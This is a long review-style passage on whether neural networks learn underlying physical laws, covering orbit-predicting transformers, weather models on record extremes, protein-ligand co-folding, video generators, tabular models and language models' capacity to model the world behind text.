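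The network's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Planets move little between observations, so even repeating each planet's last position would score about 0.998, judging by the errors in the paper. The network's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than that rule's one step ahead, and roughly 1,000 times smaller after 100 steps.

For the probe, the researchers created 100 small datasets whose labels were linear functions of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). After fine-tuning, the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

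The transformer was also fine-tuned to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using the correct force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. A simple comparison model, which was given the true state and averaged the forces at the two most similar labelled points, did well.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 solar systems. They then applied symbolic regression to its predictions for five samples of solar systems. This method searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r².

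| Sample | Formula fitted to the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^{m₂})) |

The formulas show that the predictions did not follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the formulas are weak evidence for that, because symbolic regression returns its best formula even when nothing fits well. For example, if m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, the formula for sample 2 is effectively a constant, equal to 0.54 for every planet in the data.

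The researchers gave a similar task to three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The formulas fitted to their predictions did not match Newton's law either. These models could state the law, so the task tested whether they would apply it to a list of numbers. Developers have since replaced all three with much stronger models.

### Whether the positions determine the force

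Part of the failure may come from the task. A planet's acceleration, GM/r², does not depend on the planet's own mass, so a heavy planet and a light one that start from the same place at the same velocity follow the same orbit. The force on the planet is its mass times its acceleration, so the orbit alone does not determine the force. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in data from the real solar system. It calls a body's mass "unidentifiable" if the body barely affects the motion of others.

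The simulated data contained almost no evidence of a planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues left out the forces between planets and computed each orbit from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. A heavy planet should make its star wobble, and the sequences included the star's position. But a planet like Jupiter moves a star like the Sun by only about 0.005 AU, which is less than the 0.014 AU width of the bins used to record positions. The size and period of an orbit determine the star's mass and the planet's acceleration, but the data rarely determine the planet's mass, which varied by a factor of 10,000.

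This makes the strength of the force very hard to predict. A rough calculation from the published ranges suggests that a network that applied Newton's law perfectly, but had to assume an average mass for every planet, could explain only about a fifth of the variation in force between solar systems.

The researchers partly allowed for this by adding the correct force at two points of every test orbit to the fine-tuning data. One such value is enough to work out the missing mass, but the network would have to store it in its weights and later recognise the orbit it belongs to, so the task tests memory as well as mechanics. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from comparison models that received the masses directly.

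The missing mass can't explain the whole failure. A network that assumed an average planet would still predict forces proportional to M/r², and none of the five formulas contains the inverse square of the distance. The mass also played no part in the test on our solar system, because the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. For a nearly circular orbit like the Earth's, the correct answer was then a force of nearly constant size pointing at the Sun.

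The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies in such a pair circle a common centre, and the ratio of their distances from it gives the ratio of their masses. The probe's results were nearly identical, and the formula for the force was m₁/e^r. This force correctly grows with one of the masses and shrinks with distance, but it shrinks far too fast. The bodies in this test were light and moved slowly, so some sequences contained little evidence of their total mass. Two bodies of 0.005 solar masses each, 20 AU apart, take almost 900 years to complete an orbit, and 1,000 weekly observations cover about 2% of it.

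### A map of space

A network that cannot give the direction of the Sun may lack a map of space, which is more basic than a law of force. *From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 paper, traces the problem to the bins that encode position. A transformer represents each bin by its own list of numbers, which starts out random, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

The researchers first studied this with a sine wave. When data were scarce, networks with 128 bins learned a better map than networks with 7,000. The 7,000-bin networks needed far more data, but they were still improving between one million and 100 million training tokens, when the 128-bin networks had largely levelled off.

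Using fewer bins blurs the positions, so the researchers also tried continuous coordinates, which make nearby points similar from the start. But with these coordinates, when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, small errors accumulated until the planet fell into its star or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training trained the network to correct such errors.

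Continuous coordinates with the right amount of noise gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data. Without noise, they could do worse than the best choice of bins when there was plenty of data. This may explain why Vafa and colleagues, who tried both, found that bins worked better.

### Two positions or a hundred

The network's internal representation depended on its context length, the number of past positions it could see. Better predictions alone did not make it compute forces. The researchers used linear probes to look for the force (its strength and its two components) and for the shape of the ellipse, described by the lengths of its two axes and a vector along the long axis whose length increases with the eccentricity e. The table gives approximate R² values.

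| Context length | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

An R² of 0.9 leaves 10% of the variation unexplained, while 0.999 leaves 0.1%. The network with a context of two positions therefore represented the force much more precisely, while the one with 100 positions did so for the ellipse. Between these lengths, the ellipse was represented more precisely relative to the force as the context grew.

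The network that represented the ellipse predicted orbits more accurately. The researchers attribute this to its resistance to noise, and a simple calculation supports their explanation. Suppose each recorded position has an independent error of typical size σ. Extending a straight line through the last two positions gives an error of about 2.2σ after one step and 71σ after fifty. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out much of the error. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's method if the network could see a long history.

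The result for the force needs some caution. Rearranging the step formula gives

acceleration × Δt² = r_t's successor − 2r_t + r_{t−1},

where the successor is the next position. When steps are short, any network that holds two past positions and an accurate prediction of the next one therefore contains the components of the force almost automatically. The strength of the force is better evidence, because it is not a linear function of these positions. Probes also cannot show that the network uses the force to make its predictions, which would take an intervention like the edits to Othello boards.

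The researchers speculate that a network that has found the mechanism would also work in situations unlike its training data. A short context has a clear advantage after a sudden push, because two new positions replace all the network's information about the old orbit. Both networks would probably fail if a third body were added. A network trained only on planets pulled by one star can learn how strong the pull is at each distance from that star without learning that other bodies pull too.

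### Later evidence

Later studies bear on this speculation only indirectly. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) compares two learned representations of physical systems, one trained together with a transformer and the other with a GRU, a type of recurrent network. It freezes each representation and trains new predictors on it, using either the last 20 frames or only the last four as input. Over 44 steps, the shorter history harmed predictions more with the transformer's representation than with the GRU's, which kept its accuracy. The GRU result fits the idea that training can favour local rules, but the experiment did not involve orbits or look for a force.

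*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that a predictive model trained on simulated orbits recovered Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's orbital frequency to the size of its orbit. The fitted exponent was −1.4991, compared with the theoretical −1.5. The law holds for isolated planets in both Kepler's and Newton's accounts of orbital motion, so the result cannot show whether the model computes a force.

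Training can also make a model less accurate on unfamiliar systems as it becomes more accurate on familiar ones. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) found this trade-off early in training. The transformers forecast systems they had never seen by using the observations in their context to estimate how probabilities spread over each system's possible states. This method differs from both Kepler's and Newton's, and it requires no general law of force.

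Slides from a talk published by the GoldLab Foundation (2026) give a small example of a missing constraint. A transformer with a million parameters had less than half the error of a much smaller graph network on trajectories like those in its training data. But when the motion started in a plane, which was outside the training conditions, the transformer predicted that it would leave the plane. This is wrong because forces that act within a plane cannot push anything out of it. The slides give few details of the experiment.

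### Building in the laws of motion

Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network by building much more physics into its design. They used a graph network, which represents each body as a node and applies the same learned function to every pair of bodies. The data gave the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) every 30 minutes for 30 years. These positions came from NASA's Horizons system, which relies on gravitational calculations fitted to observations.

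For each pair of bodies, the learned function takes the displacement between them and outputs a vector that plays the role of a force. The network gives the other body the same vector in the opposite direction, as Newton's third law requires. It then adds up all the vectors acting on a body and divides by a learned number:

acceleration of body i = (sum of the vectors acting on i) / v_i.

This is Newton's second law, so v_i serves as the body's mass, with the Sun's value fixed at 1. The researchers also randomly rotated the data during training, which made the network less likely to favor any direction. The network still had to learn the masses and how the force depends on distance and mass.

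The trained network predicted accelerations well, but its simulated orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months. The researchers then applied symbolic regression to the learned function. Out of more than 100 million formulas, the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³,

which is Newton's law. It predicted the orbits better than the network from which it came. When the researchers put the formula into the network in place of the learned function and estimated the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from about 9.1% to 1.6%. The largest errors still tended to be for bodies with little influence on others, as the argument about unidentifiable masses predicts.

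Lemos and colleagues expect the formula to work at any scale, even for galaxies, but expect the network to be accurate only on inputs like its training data, even if its learned function closely matches the law within the training range. They got from the network to a comprehensive model by searching for a simple formula.

Adding a body is also less of a problem for this method than for the transformers, because the method applies the same function to every pair of bodies. A new planet only adds more pairs and one unknown mass. A transformer that receives a list of coordinates would have to learn from data that one rule governs all pairs, and it could not learn this from the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, which included no forces between planets.

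However, *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), a review, notes that physical assumptions built too rigidly into a model can suppress the effect that researchers hope to find. For example, a network that obeys Newton's third law by design cannot learn a force that violates it. The success of Lemos and colleagues is therefore evidence that orbital data can determine the law of gravitation once the laws of motion are given, but not that a network would find the laws of motion by itself.

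### The harmonic oscillator

A simpler system makes it easier to test which method a transformer uses. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, studied the harmonic oscillator, which describes a weight on a spring:

d²x/dt² + 2γ dx/dt + ω²x = 0.

Here ω sets how fast the weight oscillates and γ is the strength of the friction. The researchers trained 25 small transformers of different sizes on 5,000 series without friction. At each step, the networks received position x and velocity v and predicted both for the next step. They also predicted well at frequencies outside the training range.

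Without friction, the exact rule for one step is

x_{t+1} = x_t cos(ωΔt) + (v_t/ω) sin(ωΔt),

v_{t+1} = v_t cos(ωΔt) − ωx_t sin(ωΔt).

The four coefficients that multiply x_t and v_t form a table called a matrix exponential. A network that uses this method has to infer the coefficients from earlier steps before it can apply them to the current state. The researchers compared this method with two approximate methods that work well only for short steps. One combines several past steps, and the other adds up increasingly small corrections.

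Probes found the quantities needed for all three methods, but found those for the matrix exponential most clearly, with a best R² of 0.84 compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for the others. This is weak evidence by itself, because all three sets of quantities depend on the same ω and Δt. The researchers therefore replaced part of each network's activations with values calculated only from the quantities one method needs. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than a baseline guess, compared with 11 for each of the other methods. When the researchers calculated the replacement values from a different Δt, the predictions changed accordingly.

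These interventions are stronger evidence than the probes on orbits, since they show that the information affects the predictions. The method also depends on the current state, as Newton's does, although the networks had a long history available. But the networks received the velocity directly and used the history to infer the coefficients, which makes the task easier than predicting orbits from positions. A network could also apply the method without representing the spring's force, because the sines and cosines in the coefficients already come from solving the equation of motion.

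It is unclear how far the result extends. The researchers used only noise-free data, and the evidence was much weaker when they added friction. The best R² for the matrix exponential fell from 0.84 to 0.54, and the share of variation in a network's activations that the matrix exponential could explain fell from 0.78 to 0.16. This method also solves the equation exactly with friction, so the mathematics does not account for the weaker evidence. The networks may have used another method, or represented the same one in a form that the probes missed.

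## Learned simulators of weather, molecules and moving objects

An isolated planet or a weight on a spring has one type of motion, but many natural systems have several. A nerve cell, for example, can either stay at rest or keep firing. If the training data include only one of these behaviours, a network has to predict the others without any examples of them.

### Systems with several long-run behaviours

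A simple rule with one variable shows the problem:

dx/dt = x − x³.

x settles at 1 from any positive starting value and at −1 from any negative one. The starting points that lead to the same long-run behaviour form a basin of attraction. If every recorded run starts in the positive basin, none crosses zero, so the runs contain no information about the rule for negative values. That rule could be x − x³/4, in which case x would settle at −2. The two halves would join smoothly at zero, and no amount of data from positive values could rule this out.

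Göring, Hess and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024). For systems with several basins, infinitely many smooth processes match the true one exactly in the training basins and differ from it by at least a fixed amount elsewhere. Longer recordings don't help, because an undisturbed system never leaves its basin.

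Their main example is the Duffing oscillator, which has two variables and, like the rule above, two resting points. They trained three common types of model 50 times each on four runs from one basin. The models reproduced that basin and failed in the other, and more data from the same basin made no difference. The same types of model could learn both basins when the data covered both.

Göring and colleagues then took 20 networks already accurate in both basins and trained them further on data from only one. The error in the other basin rose about twentyfold, while the error in the training basin hardly changed. Training on a single basin therefore moved the networks away from a correct model, even though they started with one.

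The result is different if the modeller knows the form of the equations. Someone who knows that the one-variable rule is a cubic polynomial has only four coefficients to find. Exact rates of change at four positive values of x determine them, and therefore the rule for negative values too. Göring and colleagues prove that a single run can be enough for SINDy, the formula-fitting method, if its list of possible terms includes the right ones and the run does not satisfy an equation made of those terms. If the run follows the circle x² + y² = 1, for example, adding any multiple of x² + y² − 1 to the rule leaves the fit unchanged.

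Weaker assumptions can also help. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) studies networks trained on many versions of a system that differ in one setting, such as the strength of heating in a model of convection. The networks must then predict what happens beyond a tipping point, where the type of long-run behaviour changes. In physical equations, such a setting usually affects only a few terms, but in an ordinary network it can affect everything. The spurious effects may be harmless within the training range, but outside it they can grow in proportion to the setting. Trede and colleagues penalised these effects and allowed the position of a resting point to vary separately from the motion around it. This considerably improved predictions beyond tipping points, without any data from beyond them.

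### A forecasting network without strong cyclones

Most weather networks learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The usual one is ERA5, and most training uses its data from 1979 onward. FourCastNet takes in 20 variables, including winds and pressures, at points a quarter of a degree apart across the globe. It is trained to predict the same variables six hours later, without being given the equations of motion. For a five-day forecast, it runs 20 times, and each run after the first starts from the previous output.

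*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such a network can extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. Tropical cyclones are rated from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centre. The researchers removed every training sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which took out roughly Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept all the strong storms. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

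The networks trained on all the data and the control networks forecast the strengthening of these storms fairly well, though the storms they predicted were somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Yet they were about as accurate as the other networks on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so a standard accuracy score would not have revealed the failure.

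The networks' training data included pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them. But those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. Wind and pressure are therefore related differently in the two kinds of storm, and the examples from outside the tropics did not help the networks with tropical cyclones.

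Training on strong cyclones in one ocean basin helped networks forecast them in another. Sun and colleagues trained networks on data that left out strong cyclones in only one basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These networks forecast that Category 5 storms in that basin would intensify, often to pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of 13 storms in the western Pacific, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. This result was not guaranteed, because the inputs contain enough information to identify the location, so a network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean.

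The researchers also tested a specific physical constraint. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and f depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. For a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 km from the centre, the surface has to rise by about 5 metres per kilometre. The storms in ERA5 obeyed this relation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts did not, and the networks trained on all the data were no better in this respect than those trained without strong storms. They could forecast a Category 5 storm's pressure fairly well without having learned how its wind and pressure fit together.

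### Record rain in Dubai

In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, according to ERA5. The highest figure for that area in the training data of three leading weather networks was 33 mm. Two of the networks, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) point out that similar storms had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the northern hemisphere. They suggest that the networks learned from those storms rather than extrapolating, and they call this translocation.

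To test whether GraphCast's forecast for a storm in Dubai drew on similar storms elsewhere, researchers trained it further on altered data. They capped the rainfall of those other storms at 30 mm per 12 hours and left the data for Dubai unchanged. The new forecast for Dubai was only slightly above 30 mm, although the network still predicted the storm's winds and pressures correctly. Rainfall in distant places had therefore influenced the forecast for Dubai. The experiment is weaker evidence that GraphCast could not have extrapolated from Dubai's own records, because capping the rain both removed useful examples and taught the network a false upper limit for storms of this type.

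Networks can underestimate extremes for reasons other than a failure to extrapolate. GraphCast also underestimated heavy rain within its training range. In five storms with 90 to 100 mm, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although the training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. One reason is that networks trained on squared error smooth out small features whose exact position is hard to predict. The third network, FuXi, forecast about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead. If the event's rarity had been the main problem, a shorter forecast should not have helped so much.

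### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three neural networks, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, a high-resolution physical model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They counted a 2020 value as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from the same weather events.

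Most of the networks beat HRES on ordinary temperatures, and all beat it on ordinary winds. But HRES was more accurate on records of all three kinds at almost every forecast length. The networks predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks behave as if they had a soft upper limit near the most extreme value in the local training data.

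Two groups replied in October 2026 that much of this pattern would appear even in a perfect forecast of the average. A network trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one of them. Suppose the best available information gives an expected temperature of 38°C with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the local record is 40°C. A perfect forecast of the average is 38°C every time. On days when the record is broken, the temperature averages 41.1°C (assuming a normal distribution), so the forecast appears 3.1 degrees too low. On days that beat the record by at least 2 degrees, it appears 4.7 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin even though the forecast is the correct average.

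Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They also compared the models on cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the record. HRES still did better, which selecting extreme outcomes cannot explain. But the choice of reference data may matter. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. On heat and cold records, the networks had smaller errors than HRES when forecasts were checked against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when they were checked against its own starting conditions. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

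A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physical ensemble on heat records in 2022. It used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not). The table gives the improvement in this score three days ahead, and the share of observed records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble.

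| Ensemble | Improvement over the physical ensemble | Records above every forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| Physical ensemble with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast (AI) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% |

A simple correction based on past errors removed most of the physical ensemble's misses, so they were largely due to correctable biases and too narrow a range of forecasts. The AI ensembles still scored better than the corrected version. Here too, the result depended on the reference data, and the AI ensembles lost their clear advantage with ERA5. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the European Centre's operational data 795,818, but only 317,268 records appeared in both. The AI ensembles again did better when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither network had trained on directly.

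Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, also for 2022, and included cold and wind. All four beat the physical ensemble on heat and cold records, while the results for wind were mixed. Their advantage on heat grew as the threshold moved further beyond the old record, the opposite of what we would expect from a soft limit. But the heat reached two standard deviations beyond the record in only 28 cases, some of them probably from the same heatwave. The physical ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often, and most of the AI ensembles' advantage came from avoiding these false alarms. In the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecast error was about 18% larger than the physical ensemble's.

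By late 2026, the best AI ensembles forecast record heat better than a leading physical ensemble. The evidence about extrapolation is much weaker, because a record for one place may be ordinary elsewhere, as in Dubai. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation. None of the studies that compare these newer ensembles on records repeats the experiment with missing cyclones.

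Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the network behind WeatherNext 2 forecast the positions of tropical cyclones better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still tended to underestimate the strongest winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that WeatherNext Cyclones, which also trains on a dedicated database of cyclones, predicts intensity better than specialised regional models. Its grid is coarser than theirs, so some of the earlier error in wind strength came from the training data rather than a lack of fine detail.

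### Warmer seas and hybrid models

Climate simulation is a harder test because a warmer world changes conditions everywhere, leaving fewer places to learn from. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models that simulate the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 when given the observed sea temperatures. The models reproduced the historical climate about as well as a conventional physical model, although some underestimated the warming trend. Their predictions diverged in tests outside the historical range, so they cannot all be right, but no observations exist to show which one is.

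These tests include raising sea temperatures everywhere by 2 or 4 degrees. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) explains that the models do not receive carbon dioxide levels as input because of concerns about overfitting. Carbon dioxide has risen steadily throughout the training period, so a network could easily use it as a substitute for the date. The tests therefore cover the atmosphere's response to warmer seas, but not its direct response to carbon dioxide. The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) concludes that success on the historical period is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a climate model.

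The hybrid model NeuralGCM solves the equations for large-scale air motion with conventional methods and uses a neural network to supply the effects of processes those equations leave out, such as cloud formation. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which NeuralGCM reproduced several well-established effects of warming when the sea was 1 or 2 degrees warmer, but departed from the predictions of physical models at 4 degrees. The equations still apply in a warmer world, but the network was trained on the historical climate, and the equations don't ensure that its output remains correct.

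### Altered binding sites

Researchers in chemistry can test a model by designing an input that breaks a known constraint, whereas weather researchers can only wait for new conditions or keep old ones out of the training data. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on the surface of a protein. A molecule that binds this way is called a ligand, and whether it stays there depends on its shape and the electric charges around it. Networks such as AlphaFold 3 predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together, which researchers call co-folding.

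These networks do very well on standard tests. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its true position in 80.5% of cases on one benchmark, and in 93.2% when given the pocket where the ligand binds. It also notes a persistent concern that the test cases are too similar to the training data. If so, a network could place a ligand correctly by learning where ligands sit in similar proteins, without learning what holds them there.

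*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025) separates these explanations. The researchers changed the amino acids lining a protein's pocket, or chemical groups on the ligand, so that the ligand should no longer fit the pocket. For instance, if a positively charged amino acid holds a negatively charged ligand in place, a negatively charged replacement would repel it. A bulky replacement can leave no room for the ligand.

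The networks often put the ligand in the pocket despite the repulsion or the lack of space. They responded to some changes, and in some cases moved the ligand partly out of its original position, but their predictions were consistently biased towards the original arrangement. So although the networks could predict the structures of many real pairs, they had not reliably learned the constraints that determine whether a ligand fits.

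Two features of co-folding probably contribute. The network has to place the ligand somewhere, so it cannot simply predict that the molecules do not bind. Many of these networks also use information from related proteins, and a few changes to a protein's pocket do not alter which proteins it is related to. Evolution rarely produces a protein with a disrupted pocket that is otherwise normal, so ignoring the pocket's details would seldom have increased a network's training error. This matters for drug design because chemists want to know what happens when they make small changes to a molecule.

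### Collisions and falling objects in video

Generated video shows directly what a network predicts, but ordinary scenes make poor tests because nobody knows what was in the training data. In a 2024 study of how far video generation is from a world model, Kang, Yue and colleagues instead trained video generators on simulated scenes of simple objects that moved, fell and collided according to known laws. They could then test the generators separately on familiar conditions, new combinations of familiar factors, and values outside the training range.

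The generators were almost perfect under familiar conditions. On new combinations, they improved as the training data covered more combinations. Outside the training range they failed, and neither more data nor larger networks fixed this. Their errors suggested that they imitated the most similar training example instead of applying a law. When no example matched in every respect, they matched colour first, then size, speed and finally shape, even though colour has no effect on how a ball moves.

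Newer video generators produce far more convincing motion. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) gives the example of Google's Veo 3, which can show a basketball bouncing down stairs in a way consistent with gravity and momentum. However, videos of bouncing balls are common, and the user's prompt already describes the motion, so the model may not have learned the physics. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises this problem with a falling apple, which may fall because the network has learned the scene's dynamics or just because the prompt described it falling.

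Current scoring methods cannot easily distinguish these. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five physical rules that it obeys. Objects must not start moving without a force, deform irregularly, pass through each other or float, and liquids must flow naturally. These checks are useful but much looser than the laws of physics. A dropped ball should fall 1.2 metres in half a second and 4.9 metres in one second. A video in which it fell at a constant speed would break the law of gravity, but a viewer checking only for floating objects might well give it the point.

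The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video generators capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. Generators can produce better-looking video without having learned these laws. To show that newer generators have learned them, researchers would need to repeat the controlled tests with speeds and masses known to be missing from the training data.

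### When a new test is not new, and a good rank is not enough

A test on deliberately withheld data can be easier than it looks. Researchers who predict the properties of materials often remove every compound that contains a certain element, or every crystal with a certain structure, and test the model on what they removed. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 700 such tasks. Models, including fairly simple ones, did well on most of them. When the researchers compared the features that affect the models' predictions, however, they found that the test materials in most tasks lay in regions that the training data covered well.

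This can happen because a compound of a missing element may closely resemble compounds of neighbouring elements in the periodic table. On the tasks where the test materials did lie outside the training data, models did poorly, and more training data helped little or made them worse. Counting all 700 tasks as out-of-distribution would have wrongly suggested that the models extrapolate well and that more data improves extrapolation.

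Tabular foundation models are networks that fill in missing entries in a table, using the other rows as examples, without further training. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on data generated from 316 physical equations. The four models ranked ahead of six conventional methods, inside and outside the range of the examples, and the best of them kept its lead over nearly all the others after extensive tuning. The researchers found no sign that the models had trained on these equations.

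A ranking only shows which model did best, and all of the models can still fail. Given 200 exact measurements of a vibration that slowly dies away, the tabular models fitted it well within the measured time range. Just beyond that range, their predictions stopped oscillating and became nearly constant within about half a cycle, though they settled near the correct resting point.

Some models also overestimated their uncertainty when the data followed an exact law. Their 80% prediction ranges, which should contain the answer about 80% of the time, contained it nearly 100% of the time because the ranges did not narrow as fast as the errors shrank. When the data were noisy, the models' ranges contained the answer about as often as they should. Most of the affected models had trained on artificial tables in which every quantity includes some random noise, which may have led them to predict noise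 even where there was none. This explanation is incomplete, because one model with similar training was much less affected.

Physical laws also have to be consistent in their units, and this can make a problem much simpler. For a pendulum of length L and amplitude θ₀, the only way to get a time from L and g is √(L/g), so the law for the period must have the form

T = √(L/g) · F(θ₀).

Someone who knows this has to learn a function of one quantity instead of three, and can predict the period on the Moon from measurements made on Earth. If the tabular models used such structure, their errors should depend on how many quantities remain after this simplification. Tenachi and colleagues found that the errors depended on the original number of columns instead. The models receive numbers without units, so they could hardly have used this structure, but they therefore miss a constraint that every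 physical law obeys.

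## Language models and the world behind text

A weather network learns from records of winds and pressures, while a language model learns from text, which is a less direct record of the world. A sentence about a storm depends on the storm, who saw it, what they chose to write, and which web pages a developer copied. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic training rewards it for giving a high probability to each next token. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn about the world this way.

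### Why predicting text may require a model of the world

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the collection of training text to a camera. Events lead people to write, some of their writing reaches the internet, and developers copy, filter and tokenise part of it. A good predictor has to model both this camera and the world in front of it, because any part of the world could affect what the camera records.

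They argue that a large model could not simply imitate one writer at a time, because what people write depends on their surroundings and on other people. Predicting a report of a football match, for example, requires some account of football. They don't expect a model to simulate the whole world accurately, because extra detail brings diminishing returns. It would probably represent a writer's immediate situation in detail and distant events only roughly.

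The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, makes a similar argument by analogy with physics. Someone with unlimited recordings of how situations develop could make predictions by counting how often each outcome followed each starting point. If the recordings contain regularities, a law of physics can express the same information much more briefly. The rule that produced the data is the best predictor of them, so training for prediction pushes a model towards that rule. Users can then apply the learned rule to starting points that never occurred in the data by repeatedly sampling a next token from the model's probabilities and adding it to the text.

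Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page contains the line "8051 = 83 × 97". Its author chose two prime numbers and multiplied them, but a model that predicts text from left to right gets 8051 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. Similarly, predicting the results section of a scientific paper may take knowledge that the researchers lacked before the experiment. The training objective can therefore reward abilities beyond those of humans.

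However, a reward for an ability does not guarantee that training will produce it. Suppose that learning some fact would raise the probability of the correct token from 1% to 90%, but that the fact matters for only one token in a million. Language models are usually scored by −log p, where p is the probability they gave to the correct token. With logarithms to base 2, the fact would lower the average error by

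log₂(0.90 / 0.01) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000065 bits per token.

A network of limited size has many things to learn that are more valuable than rare facts. Large models still learn many rare facts, but we cannot predict which ones from the training objective.

A model's training objective also reveals little about its method. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people who stress next-token prediction confuse levels of description. At the level where AI predicts tokens, the brain predicts the next piece of sensory data, and nobody concludes that people cannot reason. Developers also train current models after the prediction stage, for example with human ratings of their answers, so arguments based on next-token prediction apply to only part of their training.

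### What text leaves undetermined

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of things that speakers may want to communicate. M contains the pair (e, i) if a speaker can use e to convey i. What speakers want to communicate usually concerns something outside language, such as a window that should be open. Text contains only the expressions, so on this view it cannot reveal what they are paired with.

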